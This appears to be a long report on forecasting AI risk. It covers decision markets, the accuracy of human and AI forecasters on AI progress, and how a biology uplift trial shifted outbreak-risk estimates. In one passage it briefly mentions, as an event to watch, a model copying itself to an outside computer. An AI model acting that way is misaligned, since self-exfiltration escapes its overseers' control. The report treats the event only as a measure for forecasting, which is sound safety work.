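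The rule also corrects the price of the trick coin. Suppose the organiser flips the favourite 95% of the time and the other coin 5% of the time, and divides gains and losses by those probabilities. If coin B is the heads coin, a buyer who pays x for it gains (1 − x) ÷ 0.95 in 95% of cases. If B is the tails coin, the buyer loses x ÷ 0.05 in 5% of cases. Since B has a 59% chance of being the heads coin, the average profit is 0.59(1 − x) − 0.41x = 0.59 − x, so B is worth 59 cents.

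To give forecasters an incentive to be honest, the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option that looks worse. They can make this as rare as they like, but as it becomes rarer, the most they could lose in payments to forecasters grows without limit. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters need not know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. The theorem covers only the reward for each forecast taken separately, so someone who trades several times may still mislead others early to profit later, and someone who stands to gain from the decision itself may accept a loss on the market. Chen and colleagues offer an alternative without randomness, in which the decision-maker asks a single expert to recommend an option and pays according to the result, but this gives up combining many people's knowledge.

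The contract must also separate random decisions from ordinary ones. Suppose a coin flip decides the AI law in 5% of futures and ordinary politics decides it in the rest. The law then passes in 3.9% of futures, mostly because of the coin, but conditional forecasts that pool both kinds of decision would still put the risk at 10.6% with the law and 8.5% without it. A contract limited to the coin-flip futures would give the correct figures of 4.5% and 9.0%.

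Hanson proposes a less harmful version, randomly rejecting 5% of the changes a market would otherwise approve, because skipping a good change usually does less harm than imposing a bad one. A reader of his post asked whether the market would need to be conditional on the random rejections. In the shock example, it would. A contract covering every future without the law would put the risk at 8.6%, almost the same as before. A contract covering only the random rejections would put it at 43%, compared with 21% where the law went ahead. This comparison correctly shows that the law halves the risk in the circumstances in which politicians would pass it.

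An organiser can instead decide a few cases by coin flip, pay out only in those, and cancel the other markets but use their prices as advice. The critic who wrote about the bronze bull warns that this would make manipulation cheap. For example, suppose two firms compete for a government contract, officials follow the higher price in 80% of the cancelled markets, and a bet on either firm counts only 0.5% of the time. The worse firm could then afford to risk about 160 times the contract's value to push up its own price. Honest traders would have to tie up large sums for a small chance of profit. Others suggest letting traders use the same money in a thousand markets when only one will pay out, or selling them collateral that is valid only if the coin flip happens. A dollar of that collateral should cost about half a cent.

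### What a law, a company and a grant would allow

FutureSearch tries to get causal forecasts without randomising, by covering only certain decisions. A specific person must be making the decision and must tell the forecaster what they know, and the decision must come soon and be hard to reverse. The company instructs its AI forecaster to imagine advising the decision-maker in person and to forecast the outcome under each option, including how other people would react. For example, a public grant might attract other funders, while an anonymous one might not.

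The conditions address the main sources of bias by making it unlikely that an unseen event determines the choice. But FutureSearch justifies the method by the quality of the reasoning it has seen and by its forecaster's record on ordinary questions, and neither tests whether the estimated effects are right. FutureSearch also says that it did not fix the example of the pause in AI training. The table applies FutureSearch's conditions, and the option of randomising, to three kinds of decision.

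| Condition | National AI law | AI company's safety policy | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | No | Usually | Usually |
| Forecaster knows what the decision-maker knows | Partly | Only with access to secret test results | Mostly |
| Decision comes soon | Only near the final vote | Yes | Yes |
| Hard to reverse | Partly | Only if the company binds itself | Yes, once paid |
| Some cases left to chance | Very unlikely | For small safeguards | Yes |

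Conditional forecasts are worst at measuring a law's effect while the law is still a distant possibility, because most of what would lead to its passing has yet to happen. Forecasts made between the end of debate and the final vote would be much better, because the text would be settled, any shock would already be public, and a close vote would reveal little about the state of the world. But legislators would have almost no time to use the forecasts or amend the bill, and some might have seen classified evidence. A later legislature could also repeal the law, so forecasters would have to predict how long it would last. Few governments would decide a national AI law by lottery, and applying it to a random half of companies would not help much in measuring its effect if a disaster at any of them could harm everyone.

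An AI company can decide quickly, but its decisions may reveal what it has found. If it delays a model's release, outsiders may reasonably infer that the model did badly in safety tests and may raise their forecast of harm, even though the delay reduces the risk. Forecasters with access to the test results would not have to infer them from the delay. A company can also abandon a policy a week after adopting it, so a forecasting question should specify a commitment, such as a six-month delay. A company can practically test smaller safeguards by randomising. It could monitor a random half of its AI agents' routine tasks more closely and compare how often things go wrong in each half, although it could not learn about a rare catastrophe this way.

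Grants come closest to meeting all four conditions. A funder usually decides within months, has the application, and cannot easily recover money it has paid. It can add anything else it knows about the applicant to the forecaster's instructions. It could also choose at random, with little loss, among proposals it considers about equally good. It is therefore reasonable to treat FutureSearch's grant forecasts as estimates of what a donation would cause, but only for the outcome in the question.

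## How accurate are human and AI forecasters about AI?

Since 2022, panels of skilled forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress on tests. Such errors can change which safeguard looks best, because estimates of what a safeguard would achieve often depend on how fast AI will improve. A safeguard designed for much more capable models may be urgent if those models are two years away, but does little good if they are decades away.

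### The 2022 tournament

The longest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions. FRI rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that persuaded other participants.

Four of the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 were about how well AI systems would do on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result AI achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

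| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought all four results were unlikely. Unlikely events do sometimes happen, and the results are not independent tests of judgment, because similar improvements in language models contributed to all of them.

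The participants did not underestimate technological progress in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations across all 38 questions. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

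Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change formula, but they did not beat the trend. A median cancels errors in opposite directions, but it cannot correct an error that most participants share, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

### Monthly forecasts from an expert panel

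In June 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks leading AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists new questions each month. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public also answer them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the first three rounds, which included 339 experts. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

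Some of LEAP's forecasts were out of date within weeks. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model of 2026 to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, which makes the result less surprising. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and a commenter pointed out that four earlier models had already solved three between them.

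LEAP has also asked about a model's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert. METR predicts that a model with an 80% time horizon of two hours will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert two hours. The model may finish them much faster.

When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey had closed. This was already above the public's median forecast and close to the other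 two, with more than seven months of the year left.

METR has since had trouble measuring the best models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were probably too low, since a time horizon only about 13% longer than Mythos Preview's would pass 3.5 hours. But an organiser cannot score a forecast precisely if the test lacks hard enough tasks.

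### A proof that will not count until 2028

An accurate forecast can still mislead people, as LEAP's question about mathematics shows. LEAP asked forecasters whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. In 2025 the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and another quarter below 30%. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

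In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, gives his own forecasts as 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2027 figure is so low because the problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Someone would therefore have had to propose a solution by the end of 2025.

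AI solved two of the Millennium Prize problems in the autumn of 2026. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the equations can "blow up". About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

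On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as saying he discovered it "working with Claude". The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

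Neither solution can meet the two-year rule before the second half of 2028, so LEAP's question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no". Mayland's 2% would then get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it as a forecast of what AI could do in mathematics by 2027.

The medians of about 20% for 2030 now look much too low, although the outcome is not certain. The Clay Institute took seven years to accept the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the seven problems solved before 2026. LEAP's question also requires that a panel of five specialists would agree that the AI's contribution probably could not have been produced without AI. That may be disputed for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

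At least one prominent forecast was close. In early 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem, which press reports later suggested was Navier–Stokes. The problem was solved about 20 months later, though by a rival company. Hassabis's statement was the biggest influence on Mayland's forecasts, and Mayland was surprised that others on the panel had not given it more weight. Even in a later LEAP survey, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another of the problems would be solved by the end of 2026. Betting market odds of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis were also low.

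### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasts that underestimate the speed of AI progress tend to be proved wrong sooner than those that overestimate it. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve as soon as it happens, but someone who wrongly expected it won't be proved wrong until 2030. A 2026 count of wrong forecasts will therefore include too many that were too slow.

Some forecasts of fast AI progress have already failed. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled seeing reasonable arguments that models might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Commenters on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, compared GPT-5 with *AI 2027*, a scenario Lifland helped write. One of its projections put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5's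 was 25 minutes, and the record was still 1.5 hours the following April. The scenario also projected a score of 85% on a software test by the end of August, when the best model scored about 75%.

Company leaders and other public figures have often been too optimistic about how soon AI would change ordinary work. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and found four wrong, including claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code and join the workforce as agents. The fifth correctly predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, which the XPT's superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. But a panel that underestimates AI's test scores may still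 be right about how slowly employers adopt it.

### How a biased forecast reverses a ranking

Suppose a funder can pay for one of two safeguards that cost the same. Safeguard A lowers the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points if AI progress is fast and does nothing if it is slow. Safeguard B lowers it by 0.5 points either way. If the chance of fast progress is 10%, A lowers the risk by 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 points on average, so B is better. If that chance is 40%, A lowers the risk by 1.2 points on average and is much better than B.

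A ranks above B when the chance of fast progress is more than 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 17%, so the funder only needs to know whether the chance is above or below that threshold. In the XPT, superforecasters gave the four AI results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. If the funder used those averages as the chance of fast progress, the superforecasters' figure would favour B and the experts' would favour A.

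A funder who wrongly chose B might never discover the mistake. If the true chance of fast progress was 40%, B would reduce risk by 0.7 points less than A. But B would still work as promised, and nobody would see the benefit A would have brought.

The bias can change the ranking of safeguards only when their benefits depend differently on the pace of progress. If a third safeguard lowered the risk by 2 points under fast progress and did nothing under slow progress, A would be the better choice whatever the chance of fast progress. A funder comparing two projects that both prepare for very capable AI may therefore get the right ranking from a panel that is too sceptical about both.

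Underestimating progress also distorts the choice of which events to watch. In the earlier example of a model copying itself to an outside computer, where the answer moved the forecast of extinction to 10% or 2.5%, the expected squared change is

P(C) × P(not C) × (10% − 2.5%)²

If forecasters put the event's chance at 5% when it is really 20%, the first two factors multiply to 0.0475 instead of 0.16. The event then looks less than a third as informative as it is, so an organiser might drop it from a watch list. The biosecurity experts who expected no model to match a team of virologists until after 2030 could have undervalued that test in the same way.

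### Trends and track records

An organiser can reduce this bias by showing forecasters what would happen if recent trends continued, and asking them to explain any departure from those trends. Extending trends has worked well so far. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the trend in AI forecasting scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. A few months later, LEAP asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on the same benchmark. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. FRI announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters in July 2026. Matching them is easier than beating them, but the trend projection was closer than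 any of the three groups' median forecasts.

It is hard to know which period of past growth to extrapolate. Greenblatt estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically but about every 135 days in 2025. Starting from LEAP's figure of 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, the slower pace gives about 3.5 hours at the end of the year, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted. The faster pace gives about 5.6 hours. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which gives 7.5 hours. Greenblatt's doubling times are for 50% time horizons, but METR finds very similar trends at 80%.

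The way AI time horizons are measured may distort the trend that forecasters extend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. A model's time horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extend a trend from the 2-to-30-minute range could expect too much of later models.

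The other remedy is to favour forecasters who have been right before. Suppose a funder had trusted the XPT's two groups equally. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the olympiad and superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so after the result the funder should trust the experts' view of AI progress 3.7 times as much (8.6 ÷ 2.3). Multiplying the corresponding ratios for all four AI results gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, assuming the results are independent. If one underlying jump in AI ability would produce all four or none, the odds stay much closer to 3.7 to 1.

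The experts' higher forecasts may also reflect enthusiasm for their own fields. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about green hydrogen and carbon capture as well, and that optimism made them less accurate. A funder who chose forecasters because they had expected fast AI progress could be choosing optimists who happened to be right.

On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do, reversing the earlier pattern. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. On such questions, a funder who preferred experts because of the 2022 tournament would now be relying on the group that expects slower progress.

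Asking the same question again can show whether forecasters learn from events, which is partly why Lifland runs his survey annually. After nine months, LEAP asked again how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. This suggests that superforecasters are correcting an earlier underestimate, but the question will not resolve for years. FRI hopes to find out which individuals are most accurate about AI, though in the XPT, people's near-term accuracy was unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk.

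### AI forecasters and leaked answers

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they can answer far more questions than a human panel. Testing them fairly is difficult because answers can leak. Developers often backtest a system, which means asking it about past events while limiting it to information from before those events. But the answer may be in the model's training data, or a search may return a page updated after the event.

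Leaked answers to a minority of questions can hide a large difference in skill. In October 2025, FRI reported average Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, its best-performing model, and 0.081 for superforecasters. If the answers to one question in five had leaked to GPT-4.5 and it had scored a perfect zero on those, its average would also have been about 0.081.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, avoids this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet. Half of its questions come from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from betting markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). The data do not reveal a difference,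 though one may still exist. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, a first for an AI.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions up to two years later, using a statistical adjustment for difficulty. FRI acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has a financial interest in the answer. The comparison also favors the humans in one respect. A reader of FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that it sets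 a single AI system against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, because GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined this for all the systems and human groups on ForecastBench. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correcting for multiple tests. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the entrants, because it used market prices from ten days after the ones they saw. Still, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying the prices they saw.

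The superforecasters saw the market prices too. They and Cassi's system came closest to showing that they could improve on the market. Other systems seem to depend heavily on its prices. ForecastBench runs some simple AI models with and without the price. On its scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models lack the search tools of the best systems, so the test exaggerates how much a top system relies on prices. Still, few questions about an AI safeguard or grant have an active market to copy, so a high rank on ForecastBench may not carry over to them.

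### Level with the professionals

Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which its professional forecasters, known as Pros, answer the same new questions as AI bots, and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus compares a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 on 99 questions in spring 2026. That spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

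By the summer 2026 contest, there was almost no gap between the bot team and the Pros (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The bot team scored −0.26, a difference far too small to show that the Pros were ahead (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still took the top four places, but they held six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. The bot team's score depended heavily on which bots were chosen, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

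These results have changed some sceptics' minds. By August, de Neufville (2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*) thought language models were close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system came third in Metaculus's main spring tournament. Alexander (2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*) relays a start-up founder's claim that the founder's AI turned $35 into $2 million on a betting site in seven months. Founders whose bots lose money have less reason to talk about them, so the live contests are better evidence.

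The contests show that the best AI systems forecast about as well as top humans on questions that resolve within months. Few of those questions were about AI progress. Typical ones were about how many cars Tesla would deliver or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares. A bot could do well on them and still underestimate AI progress for the same reasons people have. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most subjects, but it would have made forecasts of AI test results since 2022 worse. Before using a bot to choose between safeguards, a funder should check its record on AI questions and whether it beats simply extrapolating the trend.

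## Do near-term results move estimates of long-run risk?

A near-term result is useful as feedback only if people revise their estimate of the larger risk when they learn it. The value of information (VOI) scores described earlier depend on how forecasters say they would revise their estimates, and researchers have rarely been able to compare that with how they actually did. The best opportunity so far came from a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. The larger risk in that case was an epidemic in 2028, which is much closer than extinction by 2100.

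### Forecasts before and after a trial

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether novices could put such advice into practice. Active Site randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups for eight weeks. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

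The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came in. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to succeed. The virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 16% and 8%. However, the forecaster groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

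The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 took a second survey after learning the results, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues' summary describes most forecasters as revising downwards, but only 26 of the 65 (40%) did, while 30 kept their forecast and 9 raised it.

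FRI did not randomise which returning forecasters learned the results of the novices' randomised trial. It told all of them, and also showed them each other's forecasts, so some of the fall may have come from peer influence or from three months of other news. The forecasts also moved much closer together, which either the trial results or the other forecasts could explain. The change is small enough that the choice of sample matters too. One chart gives a median of 0.2% where the text gives 0.3%, which Parry and colleagues attribute to counting all 77 original forecasters instead of the 65 who came back.

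### How much the result should have moved anyone

The trial was weak evidence against one of the forecasters' expectations and strong evidence that they had overestimated what novices could do in eight weeks. If each person in the AI group had a 27% chance of success, the expected number of successes would have been about 21 out of 77, and the chance of four or fewer would have been about one in a million.

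They had also expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 2.25 (27% ÷ 12%), and the trial did not rule that out. Hong and colleagues estimated that the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. There were four successes with AI and five without. That split is about three times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it multiplies the success rate by 2.25. Someone who began equally confident in the two possibilities should end up about 76% confident that AI makes no difference.

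Suppose, with made-up numbers, that this observer puts the risk of an outbreak at 0.4% if AI helps novices that much and 0.2% if it doesn't help at all. The observer's forecast would start at 0.3% and fall to 0.24 × 0.4% + 0.76 × 0.2%, or about 0.25%. The forecasters' fall to 0.2% was not too small by this standard.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result. Between the second week and the last, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would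 have helped.

The trial also covered only part of the risk. One of its organisers, writing for METR (2026), says that it tested novices, not teams of experts using AI to design something new. It may also have understated how much AI can help novices in the real world, who would have more time to learn to use it. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though images might have helped the models spot mistakes. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The outbreak question also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by experts. A forecaster who attributed a third of the 0.3% to novices using AI would therefore lower the estimate only to 0.2%, even after learning for certain that AI gave them no help.

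### Planned and actual updates

Active Site wanted the forecasters to state in advance how different results would change their view of the risk. The figures Parry and colleagues published are for a hypothetical 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models, so they can be compared only indirectly with how people reacted to the original trial.

| Trial result | Success with AI | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
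|---|---|---|
| Before the 2025 result | 27% (expected) | 0.3% |
| After the 2025 result | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Imagined 2026 repeat | 5% | 0.3% |
| Imagined 2026 repeat | 25%, against 5% without AI | 0.7% |
| Imagined 2026 repeat | 50% | 1.3% |

When the forecasters imagined a success rate of 5%, their median risk forecast was 0.3%, the same as their starting forecast. When they learned of a real success rate of 5.2%, it fell to 0.2%, so they seem to have moved slightly more than they said they would. But they had expected a success rate of 27%, close to the imagined 25%. Their median was 0.7% for an imagined rate of 25% and 0.3% for 5%, a fall of more than half, whereas their real forecasts fell by a third, so on that comparison they moved less than they said they would. Some of the difference could be because a trial in 2026 would use models closer to those available in 2028, so its result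 should carry more weight.

The answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. A forecaster's overall forecast should be an average of their forecasts for each possible result, so it should be higher than the lowest of them unless they are sure of that result. The median overall forecast of 0.3% was no higher than the median for the worst imagined performance, although the forecasters had expected novices with AI to do much better than that. Medians can break this rule even when each forecaster's answers follow it, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely heavily on the planned figures.

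*Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments in which supposing an event changed people's beliefs about a related event less than learning that it had happened. If the same is true of AI risk, the conditional forecasts behind VOI scores will tend to understate how much people would change their estimates after learning the actual result.

Experts with a theory to defend may change their minds too little after a surprise. Philip Tetlock compared how far political experts shifted their views after unexpected events with how far the rules of probability required them to. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book, "foxes", who draw on many ideas, moved about 59% of the required distance. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, moved 19%, and in some exercises they moved the wrong way. Few of the experts considered how likely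 the event would be if their own view of the world were wrong.

Two surveys suggest that forecasters never made a much larger update they had planned. In the earlier biosecurity study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues, the median forecast of a similar epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when forecasters assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test, which o3 had done by April 2025. FRI's first survey about the trial took place after that, and its median was still 0.3%, even though its question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys did not have the same participants, and some people may not have heard about o3's result. Still, anyone who had planned safeguards around a rise to 1.5% would not have seen that rise in the next panel's forecasts.

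An exact match between planned and actual updates would have shown that people can predict their own reactions, which would make conditional forecasts a better guide to how a panel will respond to news. It would not have shown that the reactions were right, because one forecaster could plan to halve their estimate and another to ignore the trial, and both could then do exactly as they planned. A mismatch is not necessarily a mistake either, because a real result includes details the question left out, such as which tasks people failed and how they used the models.

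### Track records and months of argument

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), described in the previous section, suggests two other ways long-run estimates might respond to evidence. People could shift towards the views of whoever has the best short-run record, or a good argument could persuade them.

The first would need accurate forecasters to share a view of the long run, and in the XPT they did not. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. The trial survey had similar results on a small scale. The 15 people who best predicted its results initially gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far below the whole group's 0.3%, and individual forecasts in both groups varied very widely.

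A correlation near zero does not prove that skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. Thirty-eight questions measure each person's skill only roughly, which makes any real correlation look smaller. The questions may also have been the wrong ones. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the answers could do little to favour either camp.

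Some XPT questions that resolve in 2030 may do better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 ÷ 0.91).

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views, although FRI paid participants for persuading others. They would find this puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no one will ever score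 the forecast. In support of the second explanation, they report that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

Participants have offered more ordinary explanations for why the disagreement barely narrowed. In the same online discussion, one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and by then having forgotten their own reasoning. Their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous, and a single forecast about pandemics had taken 90 minutes. Another participant had wanted video calls instead of comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These problems probably mattered, but FRI's later adversarial collaboration, which had video calls and far more hours of work per person, barely narrowed the disagreement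 either.

The estimates may also be too unstable to show small changes. When FRI asked members of the public to give the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An FRI employee thought the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions, but did not know how much smaller.

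### Nine months of AI news

People get most of their evidence about AI from a steady stream of news, not from a single result. FRI's LEAP panel gives a rough idea of how this stream affects forecasts. Over nine months, the average forecast of how much AI will matter by 2040, on the ten-level scale mentioned earlier, rose by 0.20 among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public.

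Some individual forecasts changed much more than these averages, in both directions. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. After the same nine months of news, some people therefore expected much more from AI and others much less, unless many of them had forgotten their earlier answers. The level that superforecasters most often chose as most likely also changed, from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

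The survey shows that forecasters revise their views of the distant future as AI advances, but these results don't measure danger. Someone could raise their estimate of AI's importance without changing their estimate of the risk, because a technology can matter enormously and do mostly good. Most of the experts (57.5%) and superforecasters (69.8%) expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

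### Caution or fixed beliefs

The small changes could mean that forecasters sensibly gave little weight to weak evidence, or that no near-term result can change their beliefs about catastrophe. The first explanation fits the outbreak forecasts better. People who changed their minds mostly moved in the direction the trial supported, and the trial provided little evidence about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances. Forecasters also revised more when the question was closer to the trial. After learning the results, most lowered their predictions for future repeats, to a median of 7% success with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They also cut their forecasts of whether novices could complete a longer procedure notably more than their forecasts of outbreak risk. A laboratory result should affect outbreak forecasts less, because an outbreak depends on many things besides laboratory skill.

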